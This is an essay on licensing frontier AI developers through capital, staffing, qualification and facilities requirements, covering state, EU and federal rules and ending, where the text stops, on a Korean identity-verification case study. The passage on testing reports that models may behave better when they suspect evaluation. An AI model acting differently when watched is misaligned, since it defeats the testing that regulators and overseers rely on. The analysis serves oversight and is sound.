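# Organizational Capacity Requirements as Conditions for Developing Frontier AI

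## What capacity requirements are and how AI developers are regulated now

A licence is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Governments license banks, nuclear plants and taxis, and usually attach conditions that the licence holder (the licensee) must meet from the first day onward. A capacity requirement is a condition on what the organization has: its money, its staff and their qualifications, and its facilities. Since 2023, researchers, senators and campaign groups have proposed licences for the companies that build the most capable AI models. People have argued mostly about how these companies should behave, and much less about what capacity requirements they should meet.

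A town that licenses public swimming pools could regulate them in three ways. It could require an operator to have insurance, two lifeguards with rescue certificates on duty and a filter pump big enough for the volume of water before a pool opens. These are capacity requirements, and an inspector can check all of them in advance. The town could instead require the operator to write a plan for treating the water and rescuing swimmers, follow it and keep a log. This is a management requirement, a rule that a company plan, document and follow its own risk controls. Or the town could test the water every week and close the pool when the bacteria count passes a limit. This is an outcome requirement, a rule on measured results. For an AI developer, it might be a limit on harm or a test that a model must pass.

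Most real pools are subject to a mixture of these requirements, and the types can be hard to tell apart. A duty to employ "enough" lifeguards sounds like a capacity requirement but in practice works much like a management requirement. Until someone sets a number, the operator decides how many is enough and writes it into the plan. The distinction matters for AI because nearly all of the closest things to capacity requirements in current AI law also require "enough" of something without specifying an amount.

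### The four kinds and the reasons for them

Financial requirements are meant to encourage safety as much as to compensate victims. Capital is the owners' money in a company, and it takes losses before creditors do, so owners with a lot of capital in the business have a lot to lose from an accident. A pool operator with no savings can go out of business after a drowning and leave the family with a worthless claim, and may also put off replacing the pump in a bad summer. Financial assurance is narrower than capital. It is money, insurance or a guarantee committed to a stated purpose, such as paying victims or closing down safely.

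One reason to require a minimum number of staff is that safety work brings in no revenue, so a short-staffed business tends to drop it first. Another is that one person cannot do two jobs at once, as when a lifeguard has to pull a child out of the water and also watch the deep end.

Regulators also set conditions on qualifications, because extra staff help little if they cannot recognise problems. These conditions cover technical skill and, for senior managers, often character as well. Regulators assess character through a fit and proper test, which checks the competence, honesty and record of the people who run a licensed company.

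Some hazards can be controlled only with equipment. Vigilance cannot replace a pump, and a written policy alone will not keep a thief out of a server room. For an AI developer, the most important thing to protect is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model.

All of these reasons are theories about behaviour, and they could be wrong. A pool with two lifeguards may have fewer drownings because of the second lifeguard, or because owners who can afford two also fix loose ladders. Someone drafting a licence wants to know a requirement's predictive validity, meaning the degree to which companies that meet it go on to behave more safely than companies that fail it. Behaving safely means having few serious incidents and violations, and promptly reporting and fixing those that occur. The definition includes reporting because a company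 that hides its accidents would otherwise look safer than it is.

### What a frontier developer does

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. It collects a huge body of text, code and images, and rents or builds data centres full of specialised chips. In the first and usually longest stage of training, the chips repeatedly adjust the model's weights until it predicts the data well. Engineers then train it further, using worked examples and rewards for completing tasks, so that it follows instructions and can carry out long tasks. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping somebody make a biological weapon. The company's own staff often use the model before outsiders do, so part of the risk arises before release. At release, the company either keeps the weights on servers it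 controls and sells access, or publishes them. If it keeps them, it can monitor how people use the model and withdraw it, but it cannot take back weights it has published.

### The three state laws

In the United States, the statutes covering these companies come from three states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Both take effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 only California's is in force. Developers are already preparing for all three, though, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), regards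 them as a de facto national standard, since no developer is likely to run a separate model for each state.

The state laws are similar. California and New York require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A large developer, defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must also publish a report with each new model. It must tell the state about critical safety incidents, within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and submit summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. Illinois penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier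 AI*, and New York's are the same.

These are almost entirely management requirements. The framework must cover the security of unreleased model weights, for example, but the company chooses the level of protection, describes it, and must then follow its own description, so this is not a facilities requirement. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out its law, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk controls and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the technical expertise, while public bodies verify their claims. John Bailey makes a related case in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Bailey would begin with mandatory transparency because detailed rules cannot keep up with changes in the technology. Both arguments are reasonable,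 but they assume that a company has the people and equipment to do what its framework promises, and the state laws set no minimum to ensure this.

New York's act comes closest to a licence in its wording. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which gave the RAISE Act its final form, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names and offices, three contacts, and everybody who owns 5% or more of it if it is privately held (50% if it is publicly traded). Operating without one costs $1,000 a day. A bank supervisor's fit and proper test also starts from a list of owners, but the act gives the regulator no ground for turning an owner down or for refusing a complete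 and truthful filing. The act therefore creates a register, with no minimum for capital, staff, qualifications or facilities.

New York's legislature put the new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers and routinely works with capital requirements. The office can make rules to implement the act and may add reporting and publication duties. These powers probably don't extend to setting a capital minimum, because the act contains no duty about capital to implement. But the disclosure statement must contain whatever information the office requires, so the office could probably ask each developer for its balance sheet and the size of its safety team. After some years, New York might then have the data, which nobody has now, to test whether either is related to safe conduct.

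Illinois adds a yearly outside audit, starting in January 2028. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor's report must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, "including its designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the safety rules. This is the closest any of the three states comes to a staffing condition, but it does not set a number of people or any qualifications. The act is stricter about the auditor, which must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The act also defines "covered employees" as those who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but it does not require a developer to have any.

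### Europe and China

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with international rules up to June 2026, finds that governments disagree about definitions and scope. The European Union goes slightly further than the American states on capacity. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines the uncertain scope of the reporting duty. Article 55 also requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, which is a facilities requirement without a fixed standard. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that break these rules.

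Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. In its chapter on safety and security, signatories commit to having their management bodies oversee the allocation of appropriate resources, including staff, money, access to information, and computing power, to the people responsible for systemic risk. The code, which the leading developers work with, therefore covers the subject matter of a capacity requirement but gives no figures. A signatory could give five people a modest budget and argue that this was appropriate to the risk, and the Commission's AI Office would have to dispute this based on the facts of that one company.

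China imposes a similar duty through its provisions on recommendation algorithms, which it defines to include generative ones. Since March 2022, the provisions have required providers to employ specialised staff and technical support suited to the scale of the service. This is a binding staffing rule, and neither the American state laws nor the AI Act itself contains one. But the provisions deal mainly with content and users' rights, and a provider could satisfy the rule with staff who know nothing about catastrophic risk.

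### Federal action since June 2026

Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier developers, but at the start of June 2026 President Trump issued an order entitled Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. The order led to a voluntary framework for developers, and it stated that it did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law in the same week as the order. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) critiques that blueprint provision by provision.

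In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the administration has in effect built a licensing system. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and wrote that the government had asked it to. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. In early August officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework and declined to publish it. Conner concludes that no developer will treat the government's requests as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

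The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank critical of this administration, but OpenAI's own announcement supports the central point about pressure. "Licensing" is a less accurate description. Licence applicants can normally read the criteria beforehand and appeal against a refusal, and Conner complains that developers and the public have neither protection. The approval also applies to the release of one model, whereas a town that licenses a swimming pool approves the operator and the premises, not each swimming lesson. No public document shows that federal officials look at a developer's finances or the size of its safety staff before they clear a model.

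### What the licensing proposals require of the organization

*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, began the modern debate in July 2023. It proposed licensing as one way to enforce safety standards, alongside giving a supervisory authority enforcement powers. The standards concern conduct. Developers would assess risks before release, let outsiders examine the model, use the results to decide whether and how to release it, and keep monitoring it afterwards. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released a short bipartisan framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, on condition that they maintain programs for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting. A company could hardly maintain such programs without staff, but the framework does not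 specify how many it needs or what qualifications they must have.

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a much more detailed model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It sorted AI systems into tiers of concern and would have created a federal agency to issue permits for the more dangerous ones. Permits would have depended mainly on the system itself and the developer's case for its safety. A 2026 Brookings proposal, *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, also focuses on the model, and would have a government body license every frontier model based on audits by approved, independent agencies.

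*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, proposes three licences. A company would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and would have to present detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting a system down. Cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 operations per second would need a compute licence, which would require them to track their hardware and check who their customers are. Developers building an application on a licensed model would need a third licence, for which they would declare the application's purposes and sectors. Approval would be automatic if the application closely resembled one already licensed. The compute licence is the closest to a facilities requirement, because an inspector can check whether the tracking equipment exists.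 The regulator could also set standards for physical security and insider threats. These might eventually produce actual capacity requirements, but the proposal does not specify what the standards would contain.

The most instructive text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would make qualifications a condition of a licence for the organizations that verify developers' precautions, but not for developers themselves. Large developers would only have to register, much as in New York, by filing a statement of who owns them and paying a fee, or face a penalty of $10,000 a day. They would also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organization, licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce, to judge whether their precautions are good enough. To get a licence, the organization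 would have to submit the technical qualifications of the people who will do the work, demonstrate its independence from the AI industry, and satisfy the Under Secretary that its methods are adequate. It could lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it had warned of the failure and the developer had ignored the advice. The bill evidently treats qualifications as important for judging catastrophic risk, but it does not require them of the companies that create the risk.

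The bill's financial thresholds determine which developers have to comply, rather than how much capital a developer must have. A "large" developer is one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A company that falls short of the thresholds is exempt from the duties.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a 2026 bill from Sanders and Casar, would prohibit anybody from developing AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who break the prohibition would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The ban would apply to all developers,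 regardless of their capital or staff. The agency might set capital or staffing conditions for the development it allows to resume, but the sponsors' summary mentions none.

| Proposal | What would need permission | What the organization must have or do |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Frontier models, as one option for enforcement | Assess risks before release, admit outside scrutiny, monitor afterwards |
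| Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023 | Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models | Maintain programs for risk, testing, data and incident reporting |
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | AI systems in the higher tiers of concern | Mainly, make the case that the system is safe |
| ControlAI | Training runs, large computing sites, applications | Plans for risk and shutdown; hardware tracking and customer checks; declared purposes |
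| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Outside verifiers only; large developers register | Developers: framework, audit, fee. Verifiers: technical qualifications, independence, adequate methods |
| Sanders and Casar, 2026 | Advanced development, once a new agency has rules | Stay out of superintelligence altogether; pass model reviews |

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Six representatives from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would create a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but they had published no text (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity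 for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects members of the next Congress to want heavier regulation but face a presidential veto.

If the FRONTIER Act returns in its present form and passes, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains this clause, which is aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. On a plain reading, none of those fields includes a minimum level of capital or a minimum number of qualified safety staff, so a state might still be free to require either, though a developer would surely take the question to court.

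## Deciding when to regulate inputs instead of results

A town can regulate bacteria in a swimming pool by testing the water every week, but for drownings it requires lifeguards, because a useful count would take decades to collect and the aim is to prevent them. Before writing any requirements, anyone drafting a licence has to work out which of an industry's dangers can be regulated by measuring results and which need rules about inputs.

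Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, worked out a logic for the sorting. They divide a company's activity into planning, acting and output, where output includes any harm to other people. A regulator can intervene at each stage, by requiring a plan, prescribing a technology or limiting the harm. The best choice depends on how cheaply the regulator can measure the harm and on how closely the companies resemble one another, both today and over time. As a procedure, it looks like this:

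1. Can the regulator measure the harm, or something that closely tracks it, in time to act? If so, set a limit and let companies find the cheapest way to stay under it.
2. If not, do the companies work in similar ways, with technology that changes slowly? If so, prescribe a method and inspect for it.
3. If not, require each company to study its own risks, write a plan and follow it.
4. Can the companies write good plans, and can the regulator tell a good plan from a bad one? If either is doubtful, consider requiring the people, money and facilities that a good plan depends on.

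The last step is an addition to Coglianese and Lazer's framework, which has no separate category for capacity requirements. The regulator should also ask the questions separately for each danger, because the answers can differ within one industry. For example, the US Department of Agriculture requires meat plants to plan against contamination and also sets limits for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*.

### Where capacity requirements fit

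A capacity requirement applies to the organization that will later plan and act, rather than prescribing a method or a result. It therefore takes effect one stage earlier than anything in Coglianese and Lazer's original scheme, but it can still serve two of the purposes they describe.

One use of input requirements is to substitute for measuring results. In a footnote, they treat a harm as measurable if the regulator can project it accurately from inputs. For example, a regulator can calculate carbon dioxide emissions from the amount of fuel burned, without a detector on the chimney. If the number of security engineers predicted thefts of model weights as reliably, a staffing minimum would effectively be an outcome requirement. Nobody has the data to show such a relationship for AI developers.

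The other job is to make companies look for dangers they would otherwise ignore. Suppose planning costs a company C, and the company can learn M, the net gain from carrying out the plan, only by planning. Left alone, the company plans if the expected gain, E(M), is larger than C, and then carries out the plan if M turns out to be positive. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a company with a 10% chance of finding a process that saves $1 million and a 90% chance of finding nothing worthwhile. E(M) is then $100,000, so the company will plan only if planning costs less than that.

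A staffing requirement lowers C because a company that already has to employ risk analysts can run one more study at little extra cost. It will then find more of the precautions that pay for themselves. In such cases, Coglianese and Lazer suggest, the regulator may only need to check the company's effort, for instance whether it hired people with particular training and studied the causes of its hazards. Massachusetts relied on similar reasoning when it required heavy users of toxic chemicals to write reduction plans but not to follow them. About 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

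However, hiring analysts does not turn an unprofitable precaution into a profitable one. If M is negative, the analysts will write up the precaution and the managers will shelve it, unless the regulator can penalize them for doing so. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is a company with too little private reason either to plan or to carry out the plan. A frontier developer probably has commercial reasons to keep its weights away from competitors, so a competent security team might be enough to get ordinary protections built. Delaying a profitable release by three months is another matter, and a safety team can't bring that about without an enforceable duty behind it. (Capital works differently from staff here, because owners with more to lose gain more from avoiding an accident.)

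The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, offer another way to classify these rules in their 2018 report on high-hazard industries. The report's chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* distinguishes rules aimed at one contributor to a problem from rules aimed at the whole problem. Its examples of the first kind include driver qualifications, which are a capacity requirement. On this view, a regulator who sets a staffing minimum is betting that staffing is a contributor that matters.

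Hospitals have faced the same uncertainty for decades about whether good inputs produce good results. In 1966, Donabedian proposed that researchers judge health care by its structure, processes and outcomes, where structure includes staffing models, training, credentials and facilities. In his theory, as summarized in the review *Do hospitalist physicians improve the quality of inpatient care delivery?*, good structures should promote good processes, which should produce better outcomes. Either link can fail, though. For example, having excellent nurses may not lead to good processes if the surgeons ignore them.

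### The case for inputs

Catastrophes are too rare for a regulator to measure a developer's risk by counting them. To be 95% confident that a developer's chance of causing one was below 1 in 1,000 a year, the regulator would need about 3,000 company-years without a catastrophe, or 300 years of observing ten companies. A stricter target of 1 in 10 million a year would require about 30 million company-years.

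The National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, the closing chapter of the same report, warns that near misses may be too loosely related to major accidents to support enforceable limits, though they can help a regulator see whether its rules are having any effect. A company could have many small leaks and never an explosion, or an explosion after very few leaks.

Some harm is also irreversible, which weakens any rule that takes effect only after the harm is done. A fine can't bring back model weights that have been stolen or published. Before training starts, an official can check whether a company has a security team and refuse permission if it doesn't.

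The most practical argument for regulating inputs is that officials can check them even when they can't judge a company's plans or products. When the US Department of Agriculture began requiring safety plans from meat plants, it had inspectors in every plant. But Coglianese and Lazer, drawing on a government audit, report that these inspectors could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans. An inspector who can't evaluate a plan for controlling microbes can still ask whether the plant employs a microbiologist. Likewise, an official who can't assess an AI model can read the developer's balance sheet, count its security staff and look up their qualifications.

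Some inputs also change little between inspections. Coglianese and Lazer note that a regulator may need to be present almost constantly to know that surfaces are clean, while an occasional visit is enough to confirm that a plant has installed refrigeration. Occasional visits are also enough to check a secure server room. Staffing needs checks more often than that, though not constantly, because a company can move its safety researchers to product work the week after an inspection.

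### The case against inputs

A company can meet an input requirement without gaining the capacity the requirement was meant to ensure. For example, it can give forty people safety titles but no power to delay a release, and an inspector who only counts staff would miss the problem. Fixed thresholds encourage this kind of evasion. Toner and Fist, who ran a series of expert workshops on AI regulation in 2023, recall that when American banks had to report transactions above $10,000, many customers split large transactions into smaller ones. A developer required to have at least forty safety staff would presumably relabel existing employees. A regulator can assess authority as well as numbers, as Illinois does by having auditors assess the "empowerment" of senior personnel, but this loses much of the simplicity that made a headcount attractive.

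Input rules also tend to preserve the way an industry worked when the rules were written. Coglianese and Lazer make this criticism of rules that prescribe a technology, which remove the reason to look for something cheaper or better. Capacity requirements are looser, because the company decides what its forty people do, but they still assume that the work needs people. If software took over most testing of models, the rule would still require testers, when a developer might reasonably prefer to spend the money on computing power.

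Input rules also favor large companies. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, observe that large, well-resourced companies are more likely to have the organization and money to comply with heavy reporting duties. A capacity requirement makes this advantage explicit and can exclude a small company that is careful. It may also fail to constrain large companies. Training a leading model already cost over a hundred million dollars in 2024, so any company that can train one can afford a modest safety team. If every applicant meets the minimum, the regulator can't use it to identify which of them is dangerous, although it might stop a company from cutting its team later.

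These objections are strongest against a licence that consists only of capacity requirements. A developer gains less from faking a team if the licence also includes duties that a team existing only on paper would fail to perform.

### The answers for frontier AI

The results of frontier AI development are hard to measure. Developers and outside testers can check whether a model helps with a cyberattack or disobeys instructions, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, finds real faults. But Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that uniform performance tests suit narrow tools, such as an automatic braking system, much better than models that people can put to almost any use. Carpenter and Ezell add that testers look for harms they have already imagined. Financial stress tests before 2008, for example, did not include a severe enough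 fall in American house prices.

Another problem has become more pressing since then. An outcome requirement works only if the thing being tested behaves as it normally would, as bacteria in a pool do. Carpenter and Ezell warned in 2024 that training might encourage advanced models to behave better in tests than in actual use. In 2026, both Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute reported that recent models had voiced suspicion that they were being tested, and Anthropic says this makes behaviour in the real world harder to predict. Such suspicion doesn't prove that a model would otherwise have acted differently, but it means testers can't assume that the model would have acted the same.

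The damage to testing mainly affects passing results. If a model helps a tester plan an attack, it has shown that it can, whether or not it detected the test. But a refusal or a failed attempt is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. Regulators can therefore still forbid the release of a model that fails a test, but they should be much more reluctant to accept a pass as proof of safety. Any measure that depends on passes alone, including a licence that would excuse a developer from other duties, is unreliable.

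Sources disagree about whether AI developers are similar enough for regulators to prescribe one method. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving models, describes the process of developing them as standard and the number to regulate as small. Coglianese and Crum think AI varies too much for fixed rules to be realistic, but they are looking at all of AI, from social media to self-driving cars, and frontier developers are a much narrower group. The stronger objection to a prescribed method is how fast the technology changes. Coglianese and Lazer require technology to be stable over time as well as similar across companies, and frontier AI clearly isn't stable.

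Security is a partial exception. Toner and Fist judged it the closest to ready for regulation, because standards from other kinds of software already apply to protecting model weights. A regulator could prescribe much of what a secure facility must contain without prescribing how to do safety research.

For most of the remaining risks, the procedure leads to management requirements, which are what California, New York and Illinois have chosen. Coglianese and Crum favour them and cite encouraging results from other fields, including less toxic air pollution in states that required companies to plan for prevention and fewer foodborne illnesses after food producers had to plan for safety. Those results could be measured because both harms are common enough to count, but nobody can do the same for AI catastrophes. The National Academies found a lack of systematic research on which types of rule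 work and under what conditions. Even in food safety, most American fish processors still had plans that did not comply three years after they came under a planning rule.

So the last question in the procedure, about the abilities of the company and its regulator, matters a great deal for frontier AI. It also matters for the main alternatives to capacity requirements.

### Approving each model

Under approval regulation, a company must test a product and persuade the regulator with the results before selling the product or, in some versions, continuing to develop it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines this way. Carpenter and Ezell describe a useful side effect. A drug company makes much of its money from new products, so it has a strong reason to behave well in front of the agency that will judge its next one.

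*Certified Safe* adapts the process American regulators use to certify aircraft types. A developer planning a training run above a computing threshold would first apply for a training authorization, stating the model's details, a timetable, the abilities it expects and the safety and security measures it has agreed to. During the monitored training run, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to demonstrate each one. Once the experiments succeeded, the regulator would issue a deployment card stating how the developer may release the model and what the developer must keep doing afterwards.

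The scheme's acknowledged difficulties include writing a complete set of requirements, finding reliable experiments to demonstrate them, and preventing companies from using an unapproved model internally. All three are easier to handle for medicines. Regulators know most of what can go wrong with a drug, such as liver damage, and have long experience of estimating how often it will. A failed drug can be stored harmlessly, but someone could steal an unreleased model. Customers can also retrain a released model, so that the version in use is no longer the approved one.

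Approval is better than a capacity requirement when the tests are trustworthy and the danger begins at a moment the regulator can control. Neither condition holds very well at the frontier today. Approval also requires the company to be capable throughout, because it must run the experiments honestly, guard the model while it waits, and finish the work it promises. Carpenter and Ezell note that even under FDA oversight, drug companies had, after five years, fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to study newly approved drugs. The regulator has to be capable as well. Carpenter and Ezell contrast the thin oversight of AI with banking, where American agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. In 2023, Toner and Fist counted licences to train models among the ideas that would be hard to implement, partly because agencies had so little expertise in AI.

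### Asking for an argument that the system is safe

A safety case is a developer's reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that people can use a system safely enough under stated conditions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists its parts as the objective, the arguments that the system meets it, the evidence for those arguments, and the conditions under which they hold. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them. In one illustration, the objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million. A clean accident record could never establish a probability that low, so the developer needs another argument, such as that the model lacks the ability to cause such an event.

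That argument gets harder to make as models improve. A developer must then show either that its safeguards work or that the model will not use the abilities it has, and evidence for the second claim can be much weaker if the model recognizes when it is being tested. A safety case at least documents this weakness so that reviewers can challenge it.

Sources differ on how to classify safety-case rules. Buhl and colleagues hold that a safety case must ultimately be about outcomes, while the National Academies group safety-case rules with management requirements. The latter classification seems more useful to a regulator because, although the developer makes a claim about results, the regulator can only require the developer to produce a good argument for it.

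Safety cases suit systems that are few, new and different from one another, for which nobody could write a complete list of tests. Nuclear power and aviation use them. Direct evidence that they reduce accidents is thin, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, though most practitioners consider them effective. Critics say that they can give false assurance because a good one is so hard to write and review. Safety cases depend more heavily on the organization than the alternatives do. A weak team can run a standard test correctly by following instructions, but it will struggle to find flaws in its own argument. Requiring qualified authors, and reviewers who don't report to the people releasing the model, would directly support a safety case.

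### Setting principles and supervising closely

A regulator can also write broad principles, such as a duty to keep models secure, and argue with each company about what those principles require. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting this way. Regulators and outside parties would closely supervise compliance, governments would urgently build expertise, and more specific rules would follow as knowledge improved.

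The recommendation rests on seven stated assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to improve safety practices, and that they can cope with regulatory uncertainty. The weakest is probably that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. That may well be true, but the meat inspectors show that an agency can be bad at both. If the supervisor can't tell an adequate practice from a poor one, the company is left to regulate itself under the principles.

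Principles are better than detailed rules when good practice changes faster than an agency can amend its rules and the supervisor has enough expertise to win an argument with the company. The company also needs staff who can answer the supervisor's questions. Carpenter and Ezell note that regulators often require a company to have a compliance or regulatory affairs department, which produces data for the agency and makes the company easier to observe. This is a capacity requirement whose main purpose is to make other rules enforceable.

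The National Academies advise regulators to consider whether companies can meet their obligations, and to be wary of any design where companies lack that ability and it can't be developed. Anyone drafting a licence can therefore ask which duty each minimum capacity requirement supports. A minimum number of qualified reviewers makes sense if the licence also requires a safety case, and the regulator can set the number by estimating how much reviewing the safety case needs. A minimum that supports no particular duty needs evidence that companies meeting it behave more safely.

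## Testing whether a requirement predicts safe conduct: Korea's identity verification licence

It is hard to check whether a capital or staffing minimum predicts safe conduct once a licence is in force, because companies below the minimum can't operate and nobody sees how they would have behaved. A good place to try is South Korea, which since 2011 has licensed companies that confirm people's identities online. Applicants must meet requirements for capital, staff, facilities and a security plan. All three of the country's big mobile carriers hold the licence, and serious breaches came to light at each of them in 2025.

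### How to test a requirement

The test has five steps:

1. Define the conduct. Decide beforehand which incidents and violations count, over how many years, and how fast a company has to report and fix them. An analyst who decides afterwards can nearly always find a definition that flatters the requirement.
2. Find variation in the input. Some companies have to meet the requirement while others fall short, or some have to exceed it by much more than others.
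3. Compare outcomes, allowing for size. A company with 20 million customers attracts more thieves than one with 20,000.
4. Rule out selection bias and reporting bias.
5. Count the safe companies that the requirement shuts out.

Most of the work is ruling out selection bias, which arises when companies that meet a requirement differ from the rest in some other way that affects safety. Companies with a lot of capital may also have better managers, which would make capital look useful even if it did nothing. Or they may hold more valuable data, which would make capital look harmful. An analyst can reduce the problem by comparing companies just above the minimum with those just below it, since they probably resemble each other in most other ways. Following the same companies before and after a new minimum takes effect also helps.

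Reporting bias arises because researchers can only count incidents that somebody found and disclosed. A company with a good security team finds more break-ins than a company with a poor one, so it can look less secure. One remedy is to count only incidents that outsiders would notice, such as customer data being offered for sale. Inspectors could also search a random sample of companies from both groups equally thoroughly.

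### An example with 100 applicants

Suppose 100 companies apply for a licence, and 10 of them would have a serious failure if they got one. The regulator sets a capital minimum and rejects the 20 applicants that don't meet it. Of those 20, 4 would have had a serious failure.

| | Would fail | Would be safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Rejected | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| All applicants | 10 | 90 | 100 |

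The failure rate drops from 10% (10 of 100) to 7.5% (6 of 80). The requirement has some predictive validity, because 20% of the rejected companies would have failed, compared with 7.5% of the admitted ones. But it is a crude filter that admits 6 of the 10 dangerous companies and excludes 16 safe ones, four for every failure it prevents. Using it is worthwhile only if one failure does more harm than four safe companies do good, which is plausible for an AI catastrophe but less so for a leaked list of phone numbers.

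Some of the apparent benefit comes from having fewer companies. If the regulator rejected 20 applicants by lottery, it would exclude 2 of the dangerous ones on average, so the number of failures would fall from 10 to 8 while the rate stayed at 10%. About 11% of the time, a lottery would exclude 4 or more of the 10 and so do at least as well as the capital minimum. A single round of 100 applicants is therefore weak evidence for the requirement, even for someone who can see the whole table.

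A real regulator sees only the top row. It learns that 6 of its 80 licensees failed, but never learns what the other 20 companies would have done.

### What the Korean licence requires

Every Korean resident has a registration number that is difficult to change. Websites used to collect these numbers to confirm users' names, and thieves repeatedly stole them. *본인확인기관 지정심사 설명회* (2025), a briefing for licence applicants from the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), which helps to run the licensing scheme, describes the response. From 2012 the law barred most online companies from collecting the numbers. Licensed "identity verification agencies" may still collect them, and they confirm people's identities for other organisations. The Korea Communications Commission issued the licences until its successor, the Korea Media and Communications Commission, took over.

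People most often prove their identity by phone, according to KISA. KISA's *휴대폰을 통한 본인확인서비스 이용방법* (2023) describes one method, in which a person enters their name, the first seven digits of their registration number and their phone number, then types in a code sent by text message. Users can also confirm their identity in an app called PASS.

A presidential decree sets the conditions for a licence, and KISA's *「본인확인기관 지정 등에 관한 기준」 지정･정기심사 평가기준 해설서* (2024), a handbook for applicants and licensees, reprints and explains them. A company needs capital of at least 8 billion won, a little over $5 million. It needs eight staff who each have a state technical qualification, an accepted equivalent, or two years' experience in information security or network operations. It also needs facilities adequate for the work and a plan for physical, technical and administrative security.

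The capital and staffing minimums are low and do not rise with company size. A start-up needs the same eight people as a carrier with more than 20 million subscribers. Because the rule accepts experience in place of a qualification, eight unqualified technicians with two years' experience would be enough. The capital minimum of 8 billion won appears to refer to paid-in share capital, which the application form lists separately from accumulated losses. If so, a company that had lost all 8 billion won could still qualify, even with nothing left to absorb further losses.

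According to KISA's *기술적 재정적 능력 확보여부* (2023), examiners use pension records, employment certificates and work histories to confirm that the eight people are real and actually work on the identity service. To check capital, they read the company's registration and three years of audit reports.

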